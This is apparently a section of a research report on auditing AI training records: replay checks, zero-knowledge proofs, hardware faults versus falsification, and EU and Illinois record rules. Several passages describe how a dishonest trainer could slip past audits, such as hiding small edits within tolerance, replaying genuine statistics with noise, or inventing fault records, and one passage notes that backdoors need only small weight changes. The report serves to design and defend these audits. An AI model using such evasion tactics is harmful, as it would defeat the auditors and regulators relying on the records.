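Steps with a higher learning rate tend to stand out because their weight updates are larger. The skipped updates didn't stand out here, and the guided audit took most of its samples elsewhere.

These savings are a best case, because the researchers chose the number of samples knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The provider also reports the loss and update size itself, so it could give unremarkable values for a false step. An auditor who can't predict the kind of cheating should therefore pick a good share of the samples uniformly at random.

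In separate tests, ReplayAudit reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit, 900 each on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and 300 on one with 14 billion. The auditor needed the same type of GPU and the same software as the original run. Making the arithmetic repeatable and recording each step lengthened training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, with the largest increase for the longest sequences. Almost all of the increase came from the repeatable arithmetic, since hashing and saving the records added less than 1%.

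All of these tests used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, so there was little state to save. Restoring a checkpoint took about 0.1 seconds, compared with roughly 3.5 seconds to replay a step. Full checkpoints of a frontier model take up terabytes, so loading them would take a larger share of an audit's time.

### Replaying on the trainer's own machines

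Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the replay to the trainer's side. Their program runs alongside the training and does the following at each step:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, optimizer state and data before the update.
2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state afterwards.
3. It calculates a random-looking number from a hash of these records. The number determines whether to replay the step, which happens about 1% of the time.
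4. For a selected step, it restores the earlier state, repeats the update and compares the results.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and links the record to the previous one.

The trainer has already fixed the step's result in the second stage, so it can't cheat only on steps that the program won't check. The replay happens straight away, so the trainer doesn't have to keep checkpoints for a later audit.

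The fingerprint of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, has to be quick to compute because the program makes one for every step. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a much narrower fixed matrix, then hashes the result. According to their proof, a change that leaves the sketch the same almost certainly affects many weights. They also tried to modify a 100-million-parameter model without changing its sketch, and report that the check detected every altered model they plotted.

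The auditor receives the signed records and the final model. It can use a single processor core to check the signatures, confirm that each step begins where the previous one ended, and match the final model to its fingerprint.

With a 1% replay rate, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 1% for one false step, 63% for 100 and 95% for 299. In a run of 1.2 million steps, 299 is only 0.025% of the record. Checking a fixed percentage of steps therefore gives better protection in longer runs, though the number of replays also grows with the run, reaching about 12,000 in this example.

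Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model divided between two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It performed best when the model was spread over several GPUs, because it could copy data while the GPUs waited for each other. The tests don't show how it would perform on thousands of GPUs.

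An auditor who uses this system doesn't replay anything, so it has to trust the program that did. Liu and Sharma make several assumptions:

- The trainer can't forge the checking program's output, extract its secrets or modify it without breaking the record. In the practical version, this depends on disguising the program's code. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the disguise, but would be slower.
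- The program prevents the trainer from swapping the weights between one step and the next.
- The auditor registers only one attempt for each run, so a trainer can't keep trying until the random checks happen to miss the false steps.
- The trainer can't break the hashes and signatures.

The disguised code is the weakest of these protections. It may be enough for research papers and public leaderboards, the uses Liu and Sharma have in mind, but a large company or a state would have much more time and skill to defeat it, and complete control of the machines.

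The replay uses the same hardware as the training, so it will not detect a defective GPU that makes the same error every time.

### Judging a record by its statistics

An auditor can look for signs of genuine training without repeating any steps. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one method in 2023. As Liu and Sharma describe it, the method relies on a language model temporarily fitting its most recent training examples unusually well. If a record lists the wrong examples as the last ones before a checkpoint, the model probably won't fit them unusually well. But the model can show this effect for all the declared data even if the trainer also used undeclared data. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the method was reasonably fast but couldn't reliably detect added data.

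Nguyen and colleagues' SciCheck system combines a statistical judge with replay. The auditor first trains a reference model with the declared settings. The judge then compares gradient statistics from every step of the submitted run with those from the reference run. SciCheck also replays ten random segments of 50 steps each.

One of the statistics measures how closely the gradients agree in direction. It is the square of the average gradient divided by the average squared gradient. If someone reverses the sign of a random share r of the gradients, their squares stay the same, but the average is multiplied by 1 − 2r, so the statistic is multiplied by (1 − 2r)². Reversing 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the original value, and reversing 30% leaves 16%. At the setting the researchers used, the test should catch reversals of more than about 14% to 18% of the signs.

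The statistics failed against records that copied earlier, genuine statistics and added a little noise. When the researchers compared one such record with an honest one, their detectors rated the false record as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Only the replay caught these records:

| Share of the run invented | Predicted share passing ten replays | Measured share passing |
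|---|---|---|
| 10% | At most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | At most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | At most 0.1% | 0% |

The highest measured figure came from a small sample in which the random choices happened to miss the invented segments unusually often. One false record passed because the auditor chose a partly genuine segment and allowed too large a difference.

SciCheck took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model once, because the auditor has to train the reference model and the judge. After that, checking another submission with the same settings is quick, and the replays took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The largest network had about 500,000 parameters, so these results are weak evidence about how well the statistics would work for a language model.

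In a compute audit, statistical tests are most useful for deciding which records to examine first. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the declared computation happened, because a trainer can report genuine statistics from one run and submit a different model.

### Proving a step without revealing it

Replay requires the trainer to show its weights and data to the auditor, or to a system they both trust. A zero-knowledge proof would let the trainer convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explain that existing methods generally prove the entire training process, from the data and a random seed to the final model.

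The trainer's software converts the calculation into a long list of equations, called constraints, that hold only if every operation is correct. It then produces a short proof that the trainer knows values satisfying all of them. The auditor can check the proof quickly without learning the values, but producing it can take far more computation than the original training step.

Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, set out a formal definition of such proofs and noted that general-purpose methods would be far too slow. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training. Published measurements now include:

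| System | What it proves | Measured proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One update of a network with 10 million parameters | Less than 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter language model | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A result achieved by the finished model | 41–59 seconds |

The systems use different models and produce different kinds of proof, so their proving times aren't directly comparable. The times still show how far the methods are from handling frontier training. At 250 seconds per step, proving the 1.2 million steps in Meta's schedule one after another would take about nine and a half years. Meta's model is also about 30 times larger than the one VeriLoRA used, and Meta trained all of its weights.

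*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this overhead by proving an outcome of training instead of the individual steps. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such a proof can show that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the work it requires doesn't depend on the length of training. Because the proof doesn't cover individual steps, a compute auditor can't use it to determine how many the trainer ran.

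*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two other systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that prove only randomly selected parts of training. Both keep data and models private, but the sampling formula still applies, so they can miss isolated false steps. According to the same paper, these proofs generally don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

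Zero-knowledge proofs don't solve the problem of honest errors either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system whose proof fails if the provider skips an update or changes a setting. A faulty chip could make an honest provider's proof fail too.

### Could proofs work for a frontier run?

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the main obstacle is that existing proof systems convert a model's numbers to a form of whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. Baker and colleagues had cited an estimate that such methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

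The new proposal would prove samples of the GPUs' actual arithmetic:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the starting weights, the data and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. Network taps controlled by the auditor hash the data that passes between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step. The trainer reloads the weights and repeats the step on its GPUs.
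4. Proof software confirms that randomly chosen results follow from the committed inputs and match the network data.

Each step's proof could also add that step's FLOP to a running total and confirm that the total is below a declared limit. The auditor could then enforce a limit such as 10^25 FLOP on the declared run without learning the model's architecture. Finding an undeclared run on other chips would still require compute accounting.

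The method takes less computation partly because it checks only a sample of results, which leaves a small risk of missing errors. For each large matrix multiplication, the software would check 4,605 randomly chosen results. If at least 1% of the results were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10⁻²⁰. But one multiplication in Peigné and colleagues' example has about 34 million results, and if only one were wrong, the chance of finding it would be about 0.014%. The check would therefore miss most isolated hardware errors that affected few other values.

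Only part of the cost estimate comes from measurements:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for an improved version |
| Total slowdown for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | About 2–10% | Projected |
| Constraints needed to prove one step of that model | 2.6 × 10¹³ | Projected |
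| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Projected |

The total slowdown does not include the additional slowdown from making tensor parallelism repeatable. Meta used tensor parallelism for Llama 3.1 405B. Peigné and colleagues report that the available repeatable settings reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%, and they propose new software to address this.

Producing the proofs would take additional GPU time. The paper assumes that one GPU can process about a million constraints per second. At that speed, proving a full step would take about 7,200 GPU-hours, or seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. Proving 299 full steps would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, 7% of the GPU time that Meta lists for the model. Peigné and colleagues project a total of less than 1% of the training budget, presumably because most challenges would cover only part of a step.

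The proposal is a research plan with 13 open problems. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the number formats that GPUs use. The researchers' first target is a model with only a million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle at that scale would force them to redesign the method. The proposal doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. Many frontier developers use at least one of these, so even if the 36-month estimate is correct, the method wouldn't cover all of their training.

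### What each method needs and proves

The methods differ most in what the trainer has to disclose and in how much of the evidence the auditor checks directly.

| Method | What the trainer discloses | What a pass shows | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip snapshots, proposed by Shavit | Hashes of snapshots and matching training transcripts | The sampled snapshots came from declared runs | None |
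| ReplayAudit, by Xia and colleagues | Checkpoints, batches and settings for the sampled segments | The sampled steps match the record | 14 billion parameters for exact replay, 7 billion for a complete audit, both with LoRA |
| Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | The starting state, final model and signed records | Few steps, if any, departed from the declared procedure, provided the checking program is intact | 2.02 billion parameters |
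| The statistical judge in SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues | Training settings and gradient statistics for every step | The reported statistics resemble those of genuine training | About 500,000 parameters |
| VeriLoRA's zero-knowledge proofs | Commitments and proofs, with the weights and data kept private | The proved fine-tuning step was correct in converted arithmetic | 13 billion parameters, for one LoRA step |
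| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs, proposed by Peigné and colleagues | Commitments, proofs and hashes of network traffic | The sampled calculations match the commitments and the network data | None for the complete system |

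## How can an honest error be told apart from a false record?

One failed replay rarely shows whether a trainer made an honest error or submitted a false record. An auditor can remove the ordinary differences between computers, so any remaining mismatch means something went wrong. To find out what, the auditor has to locate the first wrong calculation, check how many other segments fail, and see whether the failures share a cause.

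### Why an honest replay may not match

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Take the three numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, −65,504 + 1 should give −65,503. But FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds the answer back to −65,504.

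GPUs add many numbers at once, and different designs group them differently. Badash and colleagues found that the matrix units in NVIDIA's Ampere chips, such as the A100, add the first eight of 16 products and then add the other eight to the result. Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all 16 together. Suppose the first two products are 65,504 and −65,504, the ninth is 0.0001, and the rest are zero. An Ampere chip should return about 0.0001, because the two large numbers cancel before it adds the ninth product. A Hopper chip should return 0, because 0.0001 is too small to register when it is added together with 65,504.

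An honest replay can fail for several other reasons:

| Cause | How it changes the result | How an auditor can rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Different machine instructions | One chip may compute a × b + c in a single instruction that rounds once, while another rounds after each operation | Use the same chip type and software versions |
| Different treatment of tiny numbers | Apple GPUs replace the very smallest numbers with zero, while NVIDIA GPUs normally keep them | Use the same chip type and settings |
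| Different random numbers | The same seed produces different sequences on different kinds of chip | Use the same generator and restore its state |
| Missing state | Without the optimizer averages or data position, the next step differs | Check that the checkpoint is complete |
| Damaged files | The replay starts from the wrong numbers | Compare the files with hashes made when the trainer saved them |
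| Silent data corruption (SDC) | A chip returns a wrong number during the original run or the replay | Repeat the replay on other chips |

The first three causes come from Donaghy and colleagues, who distinguish between getting the same result repeatedly on one machine and getting it on different machines. The "deterministic" setting in most training software provides only repeatability on one machine. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, and still got different results.

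### How much difference to accept

An auditor who compares results from different hardware has to choose a tolerance, the largest difference it will accept. A common measure is the relative error:

‖replay − record‖ / ‖record‖

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares. If the recorded weights are 3 and 4 and the replay gives 3.003 and 4.004, the difference has size 0.005 and the record has size 5, so the relative error is 0.001. This replay would fail at a tolerance of 0.0001 and pass at 0.01. Honest runs fail if the tolerance is too tight, but a trainer can hide false values within it if it is too loose.

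Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, measured these errors for AFTUNE, their system for checking fine-tuning and model use in the cloud. The provider trains on GPUs, and a protected area of a CPU later repeats selected blocks of the training, each covering a few layers over a few steps. The error in the replayed weights grew as blocks covered more steps or layers, because small rounding differences accumulated. An auditor therefore needs a looser tolerance for longer replays.

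Shorter blocks allow a tighter tolerance but require the provider to save and hash more data. For Llama 3.1 8B, blocks of two layers and four steps slowed training by 36%, while blocks of four layers and 16 steps slowed it by 18%.

Jin and colleagues also looked for the smallest weight changes that could do harm. To plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) or force a chosen wrong answer, they had to make changes orders of magnitude larger than the replay error. This suggests that a tolerance can distinguish rounding error from a single harmful edit.

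The results were worse for checking a finished model's answers. In bfloat16, some harmful changes to the model's intermediate values were no larger than the replay error, so no tolerance could reliably tell the two apart. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the error by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the researchers recommend that format as the minimum for such checks.

During training, a dishonest provider might make many small changes, each within the allowed tolerance, instead of one large one. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances for this reason, citing earlier work on attacks. Each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint that already contains any earlier changes, so no single replay measures their total. With a tolerance of 0.1% per segment, 1,000 changes in the same direction could add up to about the size of the weights.

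A tolerance also works badly for hardware faults. Some small errors fall within it and go unnoticed, while a fault that produces an enormous number will exceed any reasonable limit.

### Removing the ordinary differences

Several methods make honest results match exactly, so that the auditor needs no tolerance.

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed that the trainer share its rounding decisions with the auditor. Both calculate in a more precise format than the model needs, then round after each stage. Rounding usually removes the small differences between their results, but not when the results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. As a simplified example, suppose both round to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU gives 2.5001 and the auditor's gives 2.4999, the trainer gets 3 and the auditor gets 2. The trainer therefore records that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.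 To save space, the trainer records its decision only when a result is close enough to a boundary for the auditor to round it differently.

This method gave identical results on three types of GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. But the researchers calculated in 64 bits to get 32-bit results, whereas large language models do much of their arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer. The rounding records also take up a lot of storage.

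*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every machine perform its operations in the same order. Its software library, RepOps, slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%. On an A100, it added around 60% to both the training time and the running time of a Llama model with about one billion parameters.

The slowdown was much larger in OPEN-1B, which used the same library for a full pretraining run. Donaghy and colleagues report that training took about five times as long as with optimized standard software on the same six machines. On one machine, training took 6.8 times as long with their 8-bit arithmetic and 12.2 times as long in bfloat16. The hardware, arithmetic and comparison software differed from those in the Verde tests, so 60% is a poor guide to the slowdown in a large run.

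Exact replay on the same type of chip adds much less overhead, as the tests of ReplayAudit and ByteDance's system showed. A frontier developer would probably accept this more readily than a fivefold slowdown, but the auditor would then need matching chips.

Hawkeye, a program that reproduces the matrix arithmetic of particular NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, could remove that requirement without slowing the trainer. To work out what the GPUs do internally, Badash and colleagues fed them chosen numbers. In one test, two products, 1 and −1, cancelled while a third was made smaller and smaller. An Ampere chip kept the third product at 2⁻²⁴ but turned it into zero at 2⁻²⁵. Other tests showed that the chip cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding them.

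Hawkeye matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, and it also reproduced multiplications of matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. But the researchers have not yet built it into a complete model, and it doesn't cover the other details of attention. It runs on an ordinary processor, which is slow, so it would be more useful for checking a disputed multiplication than for replaying a frontier training step.

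### Exact replay exposes a fault but does not excuse it

Once rounding can no longer explain a mismatch, an auditor can detect a hardware error that changed a single bit. Such an error can make an honest trainer fail the audit, because the guarantees behind these methods generally assume that the trainer's hardware worked.

Verde settles disagreements between providers that a client has paid to run the same job. It guarantees that the client will accept an honest provider's result, assuming honest providers always get identical results. If a faulty chip corrupts one provider's calculation, Verde can identify the wrong result, but it will classify the provider as dishonest.

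Training Witnesses has a similar limitation. Liu and Sharma prove that their check always accepts a run if the final model matches the record and no recorded step is invalid. They call a step invalid if:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) ≠ f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Here θ is the weights, s the optimizer state, d the batch of data, and f the declared training procedure. The definition does not depend on intent. If silent data corruption (SDC) changes the weights during a step, the recorded result differs from the one f should produce, so the step is invalid and the guarantee no longer applies.

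The result of the check may depend on how often a faulty chip fails. The checking program repeats steps on the same hardware, so a run will pass if the chip makes the same error every time. If the chip fails only once, during a step that the program repeats, the two answers will differ and the check will reject an honest run.

ReplayAudit doesn't treat accidents separately either. Xia and colleagues count a missing checkpoint or batch as evidence for rejection, just as they count a mismatch. They report no false rejections in 15,000 simulated trials, but those trials used clean records, so the results don't show how the system would treat an honest run with hardware errors.

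One error can also make several samples fail. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every five steps and a fault affects step 11, replays of steps 11 to 15 from the checkpoint at step 10 will all differ from the record. The auditor should count these as one failed interval.

### How often would an honest run fail?

Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to SDC. Suppose each event left one corrupted segment in the record, and an auditor replayed a random 1% of the run in short segments. The chance of finding at least one corrupted segment would be:

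1 − (1 − 0.01)⁶ ≈ 5.9%

Jin and colleagues use the same formula for the chance of catching a dishonest provider. For an honest trainer, it gives the chance of a false alarm. The answer depends on several assumptions:

- The corrupted steps are still in the record. All six events stopped the job, so Meta may have gone back to an earlier checkpoint and discarded the damaged steps. If it did so every time, these events would cause no false alarms.
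- There were no undetected errors. Such errors are more likely to remain in the final record because nobody knew to remove them.
- Each event affected only one segment. A defective chip can corrupt many segments before anyone notices. If each of the six events affected 60 segments, the chance of a false alarm would be about 97%.
- The auditor's chips made no errors. If they fail at the same rate as the trainer's, replaying 1% of the run adds about 0.06 expected errors and raises the chance of a mismatch to about 11%.

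The 6% figure is therefore an illustration, and the real chance could be much lower or higher. It also rises as the audit becomes more thorough:

| Corrupted segments in the record | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 47% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 104 | 65% | 99.5% | More than 99.9% |

The last row uses Tremodeux and colleagues' highest estimate of the number of SDCs in the same 54 days. An auditor that failed a trainer for any mismatch would reject more honest runs each time it increased the sample.

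Measurements from smaller runs can't settle how often an honest frontier run would fail a replay. Xia and colleagues found no mismatches in 2,100 replayed steps of fine-tuning, but that result is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 0.14% per step, or around 1,700 failures in a run of 1.2 million steps. Donaghy and colleagues validated each restart of the OPEN-1B run by comparing hashes for the parts it repeated, but the run was too small for an auditor to expect to detect even one case of silent data corruption.

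### What to do after a mismatch

The following procedure is a synthesis. It combines parts of the verification methods above with the way ByteDance diagnoses faulty GPUs:

1. Check the inputs. Compare the checkpoint and data with their committed hashes, then confirm the software versions, chip type and division of work.
2. Repeat the replay on other hardware. If the new result matches the record, the auditor's original machine was probably at fault. If the two replays agree with each other but not with the record, the problem is probably in the record or in a setting that both replays got wrong.
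3. Find the first differing step. Srivastava and colleagues use a binary search, which compares the two sides at the midpoint and then keeps only the half containing the first difference. An interval of 1,000 steps takes about ten comparisons.
4. Find the first differing operation. Arun and colleagues hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step. The auditor then has to repeat only one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If it is a matrix multiplication, Hawkeye might provide an independent answer.
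5. Compare the result with incident records that the trainer sealed before it knew which segments the auditor would choose. If the trainer still has the suspect chip, repeat the operation on it.
6. Widen the sample. Replay neighbouring segments, other work from the same chip, and a new random selection from the whole run.

One-off faults make the search in the third and fourth steps harder. Under Verde, the trainer records only some checkpoints during training to save storage, and must rerun the disputed segment to produce more detailed hashes. A trainer whose chip failed once can't reproduce the error, so its rerun won't match its original record. The auditor can then narrow the search only as far as the hashes from the original run allow.

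Hashing every step solves part of this problem. For OPEN-1B, hashing took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of that time by calculating the hashes on the GPUs.

The trainer might refuse to provide the chip or files the auditor needs. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, or that the rules could make refusal itself a violation. That presumption would be unfair if the trainer had discarded the chip for ordinary reasons, so the two sides should agree before training how long to keep faulty hardware.

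### Which patterns suggest a fault or falsification

| What the auditor finds | What it suggests | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every segment differs slightly, with larger differences in longer replays | Different software, hardware or order of addition | The trainer could hide small changes among the differences |
| One segment fails, and the chip named in a sealed incident record repeats the error | A hardware fault | The trainer could have made another change in the same segment |
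| Failures follow one chip from job to job | A defective chip | The trainer may control the records of which chip did which work |
| Failures occur throughout the run, with no chip or software change in common | Falsification | An unknown software bug could affect the whole run |
| The replay matches only after the auditor changes a declared setting or the data | An undeclared change to the training | The trainer may have recorded the setting or data incorrectly by mistake |
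| One segment fails, with no incident record, and the chip passes its tests | Ambiguous | Both an intermittent fault and a small false entry fit |
| A checkpoint is missing | Ambiguous | Both accidental loss and deliberate deletion fit |

The number of failed replays is often the best guide. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and an auditor replays 100 at random. If the trainer invented 10% of the segments, about ten replays should fail. If the trainer was honest and six isolated faults each affected one segment, the chance of two or more failures is only about 1 in 700. Several failures with no chip in common are much harder to explain as isolated faults. A single failure could come from an honest or a dishonest trainer, and counting failures won't help much against someone who falsified only one segment.

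An apparent violation may also result from a rule the auditor doesn't know about. The OPEN-1B software skipped ten of its 80,957 updates because unusually large gradients triggered a safety rule. An auditor who replayed those steps without the rule would get different weights and might accuse the trainer of skipping work.

The optimizer state can provide another clue. A gradient that was already wrong when it reached Adam should leave matching traces in the weights and in both of Adam's running averages. If someone edited only the weights afterwards, the recorded averages wouldn't explain the change. This test follows from Adam's formula, but it isn't conclusive, because a chip that fails while applying the update can leave the same mismatch, and a careful forger can change the averages to fit the edited weights.

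Sealed incident records can also be false. A trainer knows which segments it falsified, so it can invent a hardware fault for each one and seal the entries before the audit. The auditor should check the evidence behind each incident and whether the total is plausible. A hundred claimed faults in 20 million GPU-hours would be about ten times the detection rates that Meta and ByteDance have reported. Unusually bad hardware or unusually good monitoring could explain the difference, but the trainer should be able to provide evidence of either.

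### When the cause remains unknown

Some mismatches will remain unexplained, so an audit needs a third result besides pass and fail. The auditor could mark the affected segment as unverified and calculate how much undeclared computation it could contain.

In a run like Llama 3.1 405B, with 16,384 GPUs and about six seconds per step, a 1,000-step interval uses about 27,000 GPU-hours. If the trainer had used all of that time for an undeclared model at 60% utilization in bfloat16, it could have performed about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. One such interval would rarely change the conclusion of a compute audit.

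The auditor should add the compute from all unverified intervals to the data centre's other unexplained compute. Otherwise a trainer could claim a hardware fault each time it needed to hide a small part of another run. A fixed limit on the total would allow an honest trainer a few unexplained errors while restricting how much compute a dishonest one could hide this way.

This approach works less well for claims about training data. Donaghy and colleagues point out that someone can plant a backdoor with only a few data points. A single unexplained step could then matter, even though it would barely change the compute total.

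## What do laws and audit proposals require of training records?

An auditor can replay a checkpoint or test a suspect chip only if the developer has kept it. EU law already requires developers to document a model's training and to report its compute once that compute reaches a threshold, but lets them choose which records to base the figure on. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, though these are safety audits. Under two proposals from November 2026, AI companies would log every workload on their chips and let an outside auditor check the totals.

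### What EU law requires

The AI Act's duties depend partly on how much compute went into a model. The European Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate text, speech, images or video and isn't limited to a narrow task such as transcription. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and the model's developer must assess and reduce the risks it poses.

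A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that a model will reach it. The guidelines therefore expect developers to estimate the compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer should keep monitoring how much compute it actually uses. The notification must include the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the developer calculated it. The Commission allows a 30% error margin, so the reported figure may be much less precise than two significant figures suggest.

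Several of the counting rules affect which records a developer needs:

- The count continues after release. The Commission treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model, so a round of fine-tuning a year later adds to the total.
- If a developer builds a model from the weights of earlier models, it must include the compute used to train those too. It can't do this reliably if it has deleted their records.
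- Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format. A developer who estimates from GPU-hours still has to know which format the chips used, because their peak speed depends on it.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains three measures, including a standard form for describing a model. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarizes the third measure as requiring developers to keep this documentation accurate, secure and protected from unauthorized changes. The measure thus covers two of the four properties of a good record, accuracy and freedom from alteration, but it applies only to the documentation, not to the raw logs behind it.

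The guidelines' annex on training compute sets no standard for complete logs, no period for keeping checkpoints, no rule for corrupted data and no requirement for independent replay. A developer could follow the annex by making a careful estimate, even if very few records survived.

The AI Act allows the European Commission to specify how developers should measure and calculate such figures, so more detailed rules may come later. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed signatories to following any such rules when they report compute and energy use. The stated aim was to make the documentation comparable and verifiable.

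### What the US state laws add

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal mainly with how developers manage risk. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the California and New York laws and parts of the EU AI Act usually require transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting.

Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. Auditing how a developer manages catastrophic risks is a different task from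 confirming a FLOP total, though it may require some of the same records.

The main dates for the EU and Illinois are:

| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| EU: developers document general-purpose models and notify the Commission at 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 August 2025 |
| EU: the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois: disclosures to the state and whistleblower rules | 1 January 2027 |
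| EU: models released before August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 |
| Illinois: safety frameworks and annual audits for large developers | 1 January 2028 |

The first two are already in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the source for the Illinois dates, argues that the three state laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. If so, the Illinois audit may influence how developers keep records elsewhere, since few would want a separate system for one state.

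The EU guidelines don't require developers to retrain a model released before August 2025 if some information about its training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover. But developers must disclose and justify the gap.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report what they use their compute for and have outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees this as a first step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability. He says he has medium confidence in the arguments.

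The auditor would have to verify that the compute it can see was used as claimed, and that the company has no other compute. Lifland argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips depends on both checks. For example, a rule requiring approval before large training runs would achieve little if a company could train on unmonitored chips.

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the system might work. Each company would keep a database covering all the compute it uses. Every entry would give the GPU-hours, chip type and time, along with details that depend on the type of work:

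| Type of work | Further details in the record |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner, code and datasets, and links to the jobs and AI agents connected with it |
| Running models for customers | The customer's account, the model, the tokens processed, a transcript where the company keeps one, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Running models inside the company | The same details, with links to any AI research jobs that the model launched |
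| Monitoring | The owner, model and tokens, a transcript where available, and a link to the work being monitored |

The company would convert GPU-hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. It would then use AI tools and human reviewers to decide which work improves its models' capabilities. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, so two honest reviewers could classify the same experiment differently, a problem that an audit of total FLOP avoids.

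Idle compute is a separate category that covers spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research and leaves 7% idle. The 66% includes a small amount of customer use that feeds back into training.

This kind of accounting avoids one difficulty with estimating a model's training compute. If a job crashes and repeats 300 steps, the company doesn't have to decide whether the discarded steps count towards the finished model, because the chips were being used for research either way. But the hours when the job was down count as idle compute, so the auditor still needs the restart and hardware logs.

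Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Each report would include the allocation, the method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities. Because the auditor could report unresolved discrepancies, they wouldn't have to either ignore honest errors or reject the whole report.

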